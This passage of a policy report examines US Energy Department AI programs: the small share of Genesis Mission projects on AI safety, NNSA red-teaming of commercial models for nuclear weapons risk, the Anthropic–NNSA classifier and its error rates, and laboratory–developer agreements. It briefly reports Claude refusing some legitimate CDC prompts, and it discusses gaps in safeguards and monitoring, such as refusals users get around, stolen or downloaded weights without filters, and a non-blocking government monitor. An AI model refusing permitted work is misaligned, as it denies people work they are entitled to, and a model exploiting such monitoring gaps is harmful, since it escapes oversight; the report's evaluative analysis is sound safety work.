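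On October 8 the department added 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects. They include a digital copy of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures, and software to run particle accelerators autonomously. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297. The July and October figures add up to 296, and the announcement doesn't explain the difference.

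### How many projects are about AI safety

The list the Department of Energy (2026) posted in July gives a title for each of the 278 projects but doesn't sort them by topic, so any count of safety and security projects has to rely on the titles. Eight projects have titles that present the protection, robustness or assurance of AI, or of research that AI runs, as the main purpose. This count excludes projects that use AI to make something else safer, such as a reactor or a waste site.

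| Lead institution | Subject, going by the title |
|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Making AI-enabled science resistant to attack (PARSE) |
| Old Dominion University | Guardrails that protect AI-driven research in real time |
| University of Arkansas | Robustness of AI models in power grids |
| NC State | Agents that defend other research agents against attack |
| Argonne | Tracing threats to Genesis research back to their source (SPOTTER-AI) |
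| University of Texas at Arlington | Trust and resilience for AI that works with EPICS, control software for large scientific instruments |
| UNC Charlotte | Assurance for AI in scientific computing, with agents that manage errors (CASCADE) |
| University of North Dakota | Robustness of AI models for batteries and energy science |

The eight projects make up just under 3 percent of the 278. Two more, GATEKEEPER at UNC Charlotte and STRATOS at the University of Hawaii, protect scientific computing systems in general, with GATEKEEPER focusing on research networks that have no outside connection. Including them raises the share to 3.6 percent. Another seven are borderline, including a Purdue project on tracing the sources behind scientific foundation models and a University of Texas at Austin project on robots that can safely handle laboratory tools. Even counting all 17, the share is only about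 6 percent.

A fusion project may involve careful testing that its title doesn't mention. The laboratories also contribute to projects they don't lead. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Research Projects* lists the laboratory as a partner in both CASCADE and STRATOS. But no plausible correction would make safety a large part of the portfolio, and the October awards, which this count leaves out, are mostly big science projects.

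NC State (2026) describes Prometheus as the only Phase II award in the July round, so all ten must be Phase I projects, which can receive at most $750,000 each. Together they can receive no more than an eighth of what the department plans to spend on Prometheus. The call set December 17, 2026, as the provisional deadline for Phase I teams to apply for the larger Phase II awards.

Nearly all of the ten projects also assume an attacker, probably because the call for proposals included "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows" among its 21 topics but not AI safety. A typical example is Old Dominion University's nine-month feasibility study with the Thomas Jefferson laboratory. The university describes the goal as guardrails that can detect cyberattacks and manipulated data. The title calls them "physics-aware", which suggests that they will check whether the data make physical sense. An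 intruder who alters one sensor reading might fool ordinary security software, but it's hard to alter a whole set of readings and keep them consistent with the laws of physics.

A check like that could also catch an unintentional mistake by the AI. CASCADE, which has agents for managing errors, seems to address mistakes more directly. But none of the 278 titles refers to AI that deceives its operators or escapes their control, or to a general-purpose model that helps someone make a weapon.

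### What became of FASST's third pillar

FASST's safety pillar was mostly a plan to build models. The Genesis Mission has kept that plan and its leading advocate, as well as much of what Stevens meant by "trustworthy" in 2024. ModCon's evaluation team tests for robustness and reproducibility, and its safety team works on explanations and attacks.

Safety was in the title of one of FASST's four pillars. In Genesis, it is one of six teams in one of ModCon's four units, and the department now more often describes the work as "validation", "evaluation" and "assurance". These terms fit fairly well, since most of the work concerns whether a scientific model is accurate and hard to tamper with.

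The biggest loss is the promise to predict emergent behaviors. A similar method survives in the guidance that Hodas and Neil Getty of Argonne are writing on scaling laws, which forecast a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computing power used. The guidance is meant to keep model teams from wasting computing time. Scaling laws could also help forecast a dangerous ability, if someone measured dangerous abilities along with scientific ones.

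FASST's request for public advice had also covered red teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but those risks weren't among the topics in the Genesis call. The department still tests commercial models for nuclear risk through NNSA, but it does so outside the open part of its main AI program. The failed Department of Energy AI Act listed risks that included deceptive AI systems, and the executive order has no similar list.

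### Whether acceleration should come first

The department argues for the Mission first on grounds of competition. The order describes a "race for global technology dominance", and the department wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. If AI can bring fusion power or better materials years sooner, moving slowly would postpone those benefits. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil stressed larger datasets and more computing power when he spoke at Brookhaven in February. Officials also present AI as a source of security. Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, said in the February announcement that the Mission would strengthen national security, from the nuclear deterrent to critical infrastructure.

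There are good reasons to put security controls in place early. The laboratories hold data that nobody else has, and the government can't undo a theft once the data are copied. On a shared platform, one corrupted model could also mislead researchers on dozens of projects. Most of the models are narrow, and if one wrongly predicts that an alloy will be strong, someone will find out by testing the alloy.

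The department also argues that it does safety-related work that companies neglect. ModCon's website lists independent evaluation, uncertainty measurement and assurance among the research that the commercial market is "unlikely to supply" in the form the department needs. This fairly describes what its two teams are trying to do.

IFP, a Washington think tank, objected that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26", and asked for clearer goals and measures of success. There is also a case that safety has lost priority. In 2024, advocates' requests included danger thresholds set before testing and research on unintended harm, but the executive order contains neither. The July awards go mainly to defenses against attackers, and the safety team has eight members for a program with almost 300 projects.

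"Lost" is too strong a word, because FASST's safety program existed only on paper, while Genesis has a named safety team with a tool under development. The critics have a stronger case about agents. The argument that experiments will catch a model's errors works when a person can check the model's predictions before acting on them, but it works badly when an agent is already running the experiment. ModCon's agent team is designing for thousands of language models, agents and tools working at once, and the department wants AI to run laboratories and accelerators autonomously. Safety research should be growing at least as fast as these plans, but the July awards give little sign that it is.

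The safety team's tool produces suggestions, which a model team can apparently ignore. The department could improve this with little effort by requiring each team to run the tool before putting a model or agent on the shared platform, and to summarize the result on the model's card.

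## Testing commercial AI models for nuclear weapons risk

Outside the Genesis Mission, NNSA tests commercial AI models to find out whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It started with Anthropic's Claude in April 2024, and by August 2025 the work had led to a tool that screens part of Claude's traffic. Nearly all the findings are secret.

### Why the examiners need clearances

An AI company can hire virologists to check its model's answers for biological weapons risk, because much of what virologists know is published in journals. For nuclear weapons, a physicist without a clearance can check only the parts of an answer that also appear in textbooks. Checking the rest requires someone who knows classified information. Hiring retired weapons designers wouldn't solve this, because they must still keep that information secret.

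NNSA's grades for a model's answers are sensitive too, because marking an answer "right" would confirm part of the secret information. NNSA therefore has to keep its feedback too vague for anyone to infer that information, which also makes the feedback less useful to the engineers who have to fix the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, describes the same difficulty at civilian nuclear sites in its *Research Update* (2026). It says that developers without realistic information about threats and weak points struggle to understand how harm might occur, design good tests, and decide what result should worry them. The problem is probably worse for weapon design, where more of the information is secret.

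### The orders behind the testing

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear and other threats. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

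Biden gave more detailed instructions in an October 2024 national security memorandum, NSM-25. It assigned the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks before their release. It assigned testing for nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead.

Section 3.3(f)(iii) required the department, acting mainly through NNSA, to "seek to develop the capability to perform rapid systematic testing" for nuclear and radiological risks by February 21, 2025. NNSA would need facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, some using Restricted Data and secret information about real threats. It would also need automated tests that staff kept up to date, an interface for human red teamers, and legal and technical arrangements for quickly moving a company's model into the facility. These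 arrangements matter because the government has to protect its classified information and the company has to protect its model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

The department was to start using this capability by April 22, 2025. It had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at the right classification level. It was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, extra training that might bring out more of a model's abilities. By July 21, 2025, and every year after, it had to send the president a summary of its findings, recommend any corrections, and judge whether its methods were good enough. The memorandum didn't require a public version.

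NSM-25 stayed in force for more than sixteen months under Trump. On June 5, 2026, he replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", so Section 3.3(f)(iii) is no longer in force. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption".

The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't order anyone to test AI models for nuclear risk. Its nearest provision directs the Energy Department, the Pentagon and two intelligence chiefs to develop partnerships with willing AI companies by October 3, 2026. These partnerships may include joint red teaming, but their purpose is to protect the companies' technology from theft and attack, which doesn't prevent a model from answering a dangerous question. A classified annex, which was due by September 3, may contain an order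 to test models for nuclear risk, but the public can't check.

NNSA can continue testing without NSM-25, since rescinding an order to test doesn't forbid testing. The Department of Energy page that gives NNSA the lead is undated, so it is unclear from the page whether NNSA kept that role after the change. Either way, the public rules no longer include the 30-day limit, the yearly report or the duty to recommend corrections. The public memorandum would not prevent a future NNSA administrator from cutting back the testing.

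*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains two commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations on the broader policy change. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, writes that Biden sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body and that Trump has brought it in-house. This is true for most risks, but Biden had already assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in the policy. However, NSM-25 set out a detailed program, with deadlines, for testing models for nuclear risks, and the public part of NSPM-11 does not.

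Other new federal testing rules don't obviously fill the gap. Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, sets up classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

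### TRAINS and the work with CAISI

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force to help carry out NSM-25. The institute, which was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, chaired the task force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that December that it was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024).

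The Commerce Secretary turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025 and kept the task force, which had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

CAISI needs NNSA's knowledge to judge models' nuclear answers, and NNSA needs CAISI, the companies' main contact in the government, to arrange access to the models. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. This should let NNSA's experts help examine a Google model without first negotiating their own agreement with Google.

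Developers also often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary chatbot declines to answer, an examiner can't tell whether it could answer without its safeguards. This matters because a user might find a way around the refusal, or a thief might steal the weights and remove the safeguards. Testing both versions lets examiners measure what the model can answer and how well the safeguards work.

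CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST doesn't say how many covered nuclear risk or give any results.

The current status of TRAINS is less clear. NIST last updated its description of the task force on May 4, a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum behind it. CAISI's agreements with companies seem more secure because they reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan.

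### How NNSA tested Claude

NNSA's work with Anthropic began seven months before TRAINS existed, under a direct arrangement with the company.

The first step was to give the examiners access to the model. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with the cloud company Amazon Web Services, and Claude ran in a Top Secret environment.

NNSA staff then tested whether someone could misuse the model to help develop weapons, and they could compare its answers with what they knew from classified work. Wendin Smith, the senior NNSA official for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in November 2024 that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that might represent nuclear or radiological risks.

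The last step was to share usable findings with Anthropic. The most detailed public example is a list of warning signs that NNSA wrote after a year of testing. The list became the basis for the classifier. Anthropic says NNSA prepared it at a classification level that let the company's team see it. Staff who had never seen the secret test material could then build defenses from the list.

The pilot covered Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and NNSA was still testing it that November. The tests came too late to affect the decision to release it, but could improve the safeguards on later models. NSM-25's 30-day limit would have required NNSA to work faster, though a company could still have released a model before submitting it for testing.

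Anthropic didn't disclose the findings in 2024, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. Its account of the classifier a year later omits how many questions NNSA asked, how many answers worried the examiners, and whether any answers contained Restricted Data. NNSA and Anthropic might have built the classifier because the tests found something alarming, or they might have built it as a precaution.

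There is a good reason for some of this secrecy. If NNSA announced that a model had given correct answers about weapons, it would be advertising the model to anyone who wanted them. Announcing that a model had failed would be safer, but if NNSA published only those results, people would soon learn that its silence about a model meant the model had answered correctly. The safest consistent policy is to publish nothing about individual models, though this prevents outsiders from learning how a given model performed.

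NNSA could still publish more about its testing procedure without revealing results. It could report how many models it tests each year, how long it usually takes to finish testing a model after receiving it, and whether it tests before or after release. This information would not help anyone build a weapon, and it would show whether the program was keeping up with the companies' releases.

In August 2025, Anthropic said it was still working with NNSA on these evaluations. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on the military use of Claude.

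### Building the nuclear classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does with email. The nuclear classifier sorts conversations into "concerning" and "benign". Anthropic built it with NNSA and the national laboratories and announced it in August 2025.

Both sides had information they couldn't share. NNSA couldn't show Anthropic the classified knowledge behind its judgments, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. They solved this with invented ones:

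1. NNSA drew on its red teaming to write the list of risk indicators. The list describes what separates a worrying conversation about weapons development from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that could work in real time.
3. Using example prompts from NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic test prompts, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
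4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic began using it on a percentage of Claude's real traffic.

This is a clever way to use expert judgment outside a secure building. Anthropic's staff don't need to know all the reasons behind the indicators to apply them, and NNSA can check the results without reading anyone's private chats.

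The classifier detects the kind of conversation that concerns NNSA, but unlike the cleared examiners, it can't assess whether Claude's answer is correct or secret. Someone who asks about weapons should trigger it whether Claude's answer is true or nonsense. That is adequate for catching misuse, but it doesn't solve the "born secret" problem.

### What the test results can show

In Anthropic's preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts.

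Anthropic doesn't say how many of the prompts were harmful, but its percentages reveal it. Call the harmful share *h*. The classifier was right about 94.8 percent of that share and about all of the rest, so

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

which gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73 percent. Out of 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

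The tool labeled 5.2 percent of harmful conversations as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the reverse, that it had labeled 5.2 percent of benign conversations as harmful, and later corrected this. With about 219 harmful prompts in the test, sampling error alone puts the true detection rate between about 91 and 97 percent.

The classifier wrongly flagged none of the benign prompts, but there were only about 81 of them, too few to show that its false-positive rate is very low. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of benign prompts would still make no mistakes on 81 of them about 44 percent of the time. One that wrongly flags 3.6 percent would make none about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the test can't rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 4 percent.

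A small error rate matters a great deal when the thing you're looking for is rare. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as "rare but high-stakes" but gives no figure. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. In 10 million conversations there would be 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch about 95. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate across all conversations | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
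|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | About 360,000 | About 1 in 3,800 |
| 1% | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | About half |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, reviewers would have to read about a thousand harmless conversations to find each harmful one. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.001 percent, or one harmless conversation in 100,000. Showing that a classifier was this accurate would take about 300,000 harmless test conversations with no false alarms.

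These figures probably make Anthropic's classifier look worse than it is, because most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with nuclear technology, and a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a recipe request for a weapons query. If the benign test prompts were mostly about subjects such as reactors and nuclear medicine, the error rate on them applies only to the small part of real traffic that resembles them. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 touches on a nuclear subject, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the benign ones. It would then raise about 100 false alarms in 10 million conversations, and about half of all its flags would be correct.

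So the same classifier could be nearly useless or quite good, depending on a number Anthropic hasn't published. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty, without revealing NNSA's indicators, by reporting how many real conversations the classifier flags in a month and what share of them turn out to be harmful.

The test scores may also overstate how well the classifier handles new prompts. Anthropic refined it in response to NNSA's feedback on the synthetic prompts and then repeated the test. Classifiers tuned on one set of prompts usually do somewhat worse on new ones, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept back a fresh set for the final measurement.

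### False alarms in real traffic

Real conversations did prove harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, users asked Claude about them, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations though nobody was attempting misuse.

Anthropic caught the mistakes with a second step it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A single question about a country's nuclear program might look suspicious, but when many people ask similar questions in the same week, they are probably following the news. With this context, the system correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

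If a second step like this dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps nearly all the real ones, 100,000 false alarms become 1,000. But it could also dismiss a real attempt that looks harmless among hundreds of innocent questions on the same subject. Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for the two steps together.

The news episode also shows why a fixed set of invented prompts can give only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. A laboratory test produces a single number, but the rate in use changes with what people are talking about, and the mistakes come in clusters.

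To show that the classifier catches real problems, Anthropic reports that it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who were running routine tests and didn't know the classifier was on. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because the red teamers hadn't written their prompts for this classifier. But they were professionals simulating misuse, and Anthropic gives no example of the classifier catching an outsider who was trying to build a weapon, though there may have been none to catch.

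The detection rate also applies only to conversations the classifier checks. In August 2025 the classifier was an "experimental addition" that covered an undisclosed percentage of traffic. If it checked 10 percent of traffic, for example, it would catch fewer than one in ten harmful conversations overall. Anthropic has other safeguards, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, so a user whom the classifier misses won't necessarily get a useful answer.

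### Whether knowledge is the right thing to guard

Some nuclear security specialists think efforts should focus on protecting nuclear material rather than on filtering what chatbots reveal. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that the main obstacle for a terrorist group is getting nuclear material, which governments keep behind guards and barriers. They argue that the most urgent question is whether AI could help someone defeat that protection. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that material is "the principal bottleneck", and suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do.

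The two publications aren't independent of each other. Both came out of 2025 workshops the Forum held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where Sarah Case Lackner is a senior fellow, and the Forum paid for them. AI companies also have an interest in the idea that the risk is best reduced somewhere other than in their models. But the point about material is much older than chatbots. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, he said he wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

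Lackner and Kara also say that developers can make significant progress on the security of materials and facilities without discussing the technical details of weapons, and so avoid most of the secrecy around them. This practical advantage is limited, because much of the important information about security procedures and weak points at nuclear sites is also sensitive or classified, as the Forum acknowledges.

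It's also uncertain how much today's models add to the danger. Some experts at the workshops pointed out that computers could sift large amounts of data long before the latest AI models. But Lackner and Kara expect new risks to appear as the models improve, so a finding of low risk in 2025 may not hold for later models.

The objection about material is more convincing against the fear of a terrorist with a chatbot than against the concern behind the Atomic Energy Act, which also covers governments. A country that can produce its own material doesn't face that obstacle, and the judge in the *Progressive* case worried about helping a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Such a country would have its own physicists, so a chatbot might not help them much. But only someone with access to the secrets can judge how much it would help, which is the reason for having NNSA test the models.

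Governments can both guard plutonium and screen chats, since the classifier runs automatically and costs little compared with armed guards. The objection is a good reason not to treat a high detection rate as proof that the nuclear risk is under control, and to test models for help with theft and sabotage as well. A classifier built to spot conversations about weapons development may not recognize requests for that kind of help, because much of the relevant knowledge isn't specifically nuclear, as the Forum notes.

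Zhang and Henderson call safeguards that developers add after training "fairly porous". They question whether restricting information is the right approach if an ordinary person with an AI model could reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to focus on the later steps needed to turn knowledge into harm. They also worry about fairness and coverage, because a handful of large companies can arrange private talks with the government, while a smaller developer has no clear way to find out whether its model exceeds acceptable limits. They want the government to publish thresholds and set up a regular process for evaluations.

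Anthropic promised to share its classifier approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily use the tool. The Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream aims to develop shared tests and safeguards. In January 2026 the Forum listed classifiers among the safeguards companies could apply, but it didn't report that any other company had adopted Anthropic's.

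A classifier also protects only a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without it. Testing before release therefore matters more for downloadable models. NSM-25 had directed NNSA to prepare to bring models with open weights into its test facilities, but the public part of NSPM-11 contains no such instruction.

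## Agreements between the laboratories and AI developers

NNSA had no legal power to make Anthropic provide Claude for testing, so it needed the company's agreement. The laboratories rely on similar agreements for most of their access to frontier models. A few of these agreements cover safety research, but most let scientists use a commercial model as a tool.

### Five kinds of agreement

The loosest kind of agreement is a memorandum of understanding, in which the parties state what they hope to do together. It usually commits no money, and a court normally wouldn't enforce it. The parties sign a more detailed agreement before serious work begins.

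Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a laboratory and a partner do research jointly. In a Strategic Partnership Project, the laboratory works for a paying customer and must not compete directly with private American businesses. A user-facility agreement gives outside researchers time on an expensive machine, such as a supercomputer or an X-ray source. Laboratories also buy software and subscriptions, much as a business does.

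Individual agreements vary, but these are the usual terms:

| Agreement | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Each side covers its own costs | A later agreement decides | A later agreement decides |
| CRADA | Both sides can contribute, but the laboratory can't give the partner money | Each side owns what its staff invent; the government keeps a free license | Either side, usually after the other reviews the draft; some results can stay private for up to five years |
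| Strategic Partnership Project | The customer, at full cost | Usually the customer, if it is a company | Largely the customer's choice |
| User facility, open research | The government pays for the machine time | The users; the government keeps a free license | The users, who are expected to publish |
| User facility, private research | The user, at full cost | The user | The user's choice |
| Ordinary purchase | The laboratory | The seller keeps the model; the laboratory usually owns what it makes with it | The laboratory, within the license terms |

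None of these agreements overrides the Atomic Energy Act. Restricted Data stays classified no matter who paid for the work, and laboratory staff need approval before they publish.

Some contracts now have terms specifically for AI data. A clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* includes a right to protect "Curated Data and Model Data" developed under what it calls a bridge agreement. Under a notice in the clause, the government may use marked data but needs the awardee's written permission to disclose it outside the government. There are some exceptions, including one for sharing the data with other department laboratories for evaluation.

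The type of agreement affects what safety research a laboratory can do and whether the results become public. If a developer pays for a test as a Strategic Partnership Project, it can usually keep a bad result private. Under a CRADA, a result could remain private for five years, longer than most AI models stay in use. A subscription gives a laboratory no right to examine a model's weights or training data.

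Outsiders often struggle to find out which kind of agreement is behind a "partnership". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) found only one contract with Anthropic on the government's spending website, an $18,960 award from the State Department. Yet an entire weapons laboratory had been using Claude. This is probably because a laboratory's contractor does its own buying, so the purchase doesn't appear as a federal contract with Anthropic.

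### Safety partnerships and tool partnerships

On July 10, 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a safety partnership to study biological risk. They planned to test whether GPT-4o, which can interpret images and produce speech, could help people carry out laboratory work. Experts and novices would do physical tasks such as putting foreign DNA into a cell, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. These tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps that someone might need to make a weapon.

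Written questions can't test this well. A novice with a perfect protocol can still contaminate the cells, and a model with a camera feed might detect the mistake. The study also suited Los Alamos, which has biologists, laboratories and experience with biological threats.

The next agreement between the two was mainly about using OpenAI's models. On January 30, 2025, OpenAI said it would put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories could use it. Los Alamos was moving Venado to a classified network. The planned uses included basic science, cybersecurity and nuclear security. The agreement also included some safety work by OpenAI, which would review the nuclear uses selectively and have researchers with security clearances advise on safety. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*,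 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the models as already running on Venado for national security research.

On February 28, 2025, the department held a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam" at nine laboratories. Scientists tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own fields. Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week, and described the event as an evaluation for both scientific research and national security applications. One day of trials on problems the scientists brought themselves can show them where a model is useful, but it is a poor way to measure a dangerous capability.

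In July 2025, Anthropic made Claude for Enterprise available to Livermore's entire staff. FedScoop reported that the rollout followed a pilot and a March event where thousands of the laboratory's scientists learned about the product. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) puts Livermore's workforce at nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and lists Lawrence Berkeley as another laboratory using Claude. According to *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a note to contractors from the law firm Taft, national laboratories had also piloted or adopted Claude through OneGov, a purchasing deal that the General Services Administration negotiates for the whole government.

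On December 18, 2025, the department announced the largest group of agreements, memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations for the Genesis Mission. The organizations included the model developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Oracle. Several smaller companies and the nonprofit XPRIZE also signed. Since these were only memorandums, their number is a poor measure of how much work followed.

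The companies' announcements were mostly about science. Google offered all 17 laboratories access to its "AI co-scientist", a system that proposes hypotheses. Anthropic suggested that Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research, and that it could help build early-warning systems for pandemics and detect biological threats. Those last two uses would address biological dangers rather than test the AI itself.

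CAISI announced the main safety agreements of 2026 in May, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department's most important new arrangement for secret computing was with AWS.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified machine

A classified network has no internet connection, so a commercial model has to run on computers within the network. The developer can supply the model's weights for a laboratory's own computer, as OpenAI agreed to do for Venado, or a cloud company can run the model in a data center that the government has approved for classified information.

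In the first case, staff typically copy the encrypted weights, along with the software needed to run them, onto storage devices. They check the files for tampering and malware, carry the devices into the secure facility and load the model. Anything that has been connected to the classified machine generally has to stay inside or go through a strict release process. This protects the laboratory's secrets, and also the company's weights if the laboratory's own staff handle them properly.

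The best public account of what happens after that is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes how Claude runs on Defense Department systems. The details of the laboratories' arrangements may differ, but the technical problems are the same.

Before each new Claude model goes into use, the cloud companies and the Defense Department test it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with an established baseline and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

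Developers can't patch Claude as they would ordinary software. They have to train a new model, which the government then has to test and swap for the old one. A classified network can therefore run a model much older than the public version, and a flaw that the developer has already fixed elsewhere may remain until the next replacement.

Anthropic's public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company's usage policy still applies, but only as a contract term that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

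This arrangement makes sense for a weapons laboratory, where a filter that blocked every question about warheads would make the model useless. Ordinary safeguards can also interfere with work unrelated to weapons. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

But it leaves the laboratory to do its own monitoring. An employee with a clearance might use a model to collect information outside their need to know, and the developer would never find out. The laboratory has to log prompts and answers, have someone review them, and make sure the model can retrieve only documents each user may read. Very little is public about how Los Alamos does any of this on Venado.

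### NNSA's Secret/Restricted Data cloud

On June 30, 2026, NNSA announced a cloud it set up with AWS for information classified up to Secret/Restricted Data. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" for such data, which appears to mean that the whole agency can use it under one approval. The cloud will connect NNSA's laboratories, production plants and other sites, which can use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also host NNSA's first work under the Genesis Mission.

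A shared cloud could make it much easier to use commercial models for weapons work. Each site now needs its own hardware, its own copy of a model and people to maintain it. In a shared cloud, NNSA could install and test a model once and offer it to every site permitted to use it. NNSA hasn't named any commercial AI model that runs there.

Sharing a cloud across sites also creates a risk. NNSA says the design gives sites shared tools while keeping the boundaries its mission depends on. If those boundaries failed, an intruder or an AI agent acting in error might reach information from several sites, whereas a failure on an isolated computer would expose only one site's. But a single team can watch and repair one well-run cloud more easily than many local systems. Whether the shared cloud is safer overall depends on details that NNSA has good reason to keep secret.

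### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

The Defense Department began discussing a new deployment of Claude with Anthropic in fall 2025, and told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too.

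In a social media post on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

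The president's order applied to the Energy Department, although the dispute wasn't about it. Hegseth's ban might have had an even wider effect on the laboratories. Battelle and Honeywell, which help run several of them, both do business with the military. Read literally, the ban would have stopped them from dealing with Anthropic even for unclassified chemistry. On March 2, Buntz (2026) reported in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that federally funded laboratories weren't sure whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work.

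Within days, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI and sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Such orders tell a contractor to suspend work under an agreement. By March 6, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to an NNSA spokesperson cited in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

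The court's account doesn't identify the projects that stopped. NNSA's best-known work with Anthropic was its nuclear red teaming and the resulting classifier, so the orders probably interrupted at least some of that work. Anthropic could keep running the classifier on its own computers, but without NNSA it couldn't test a new model against classified knowledge or get an updated list of warning signs.

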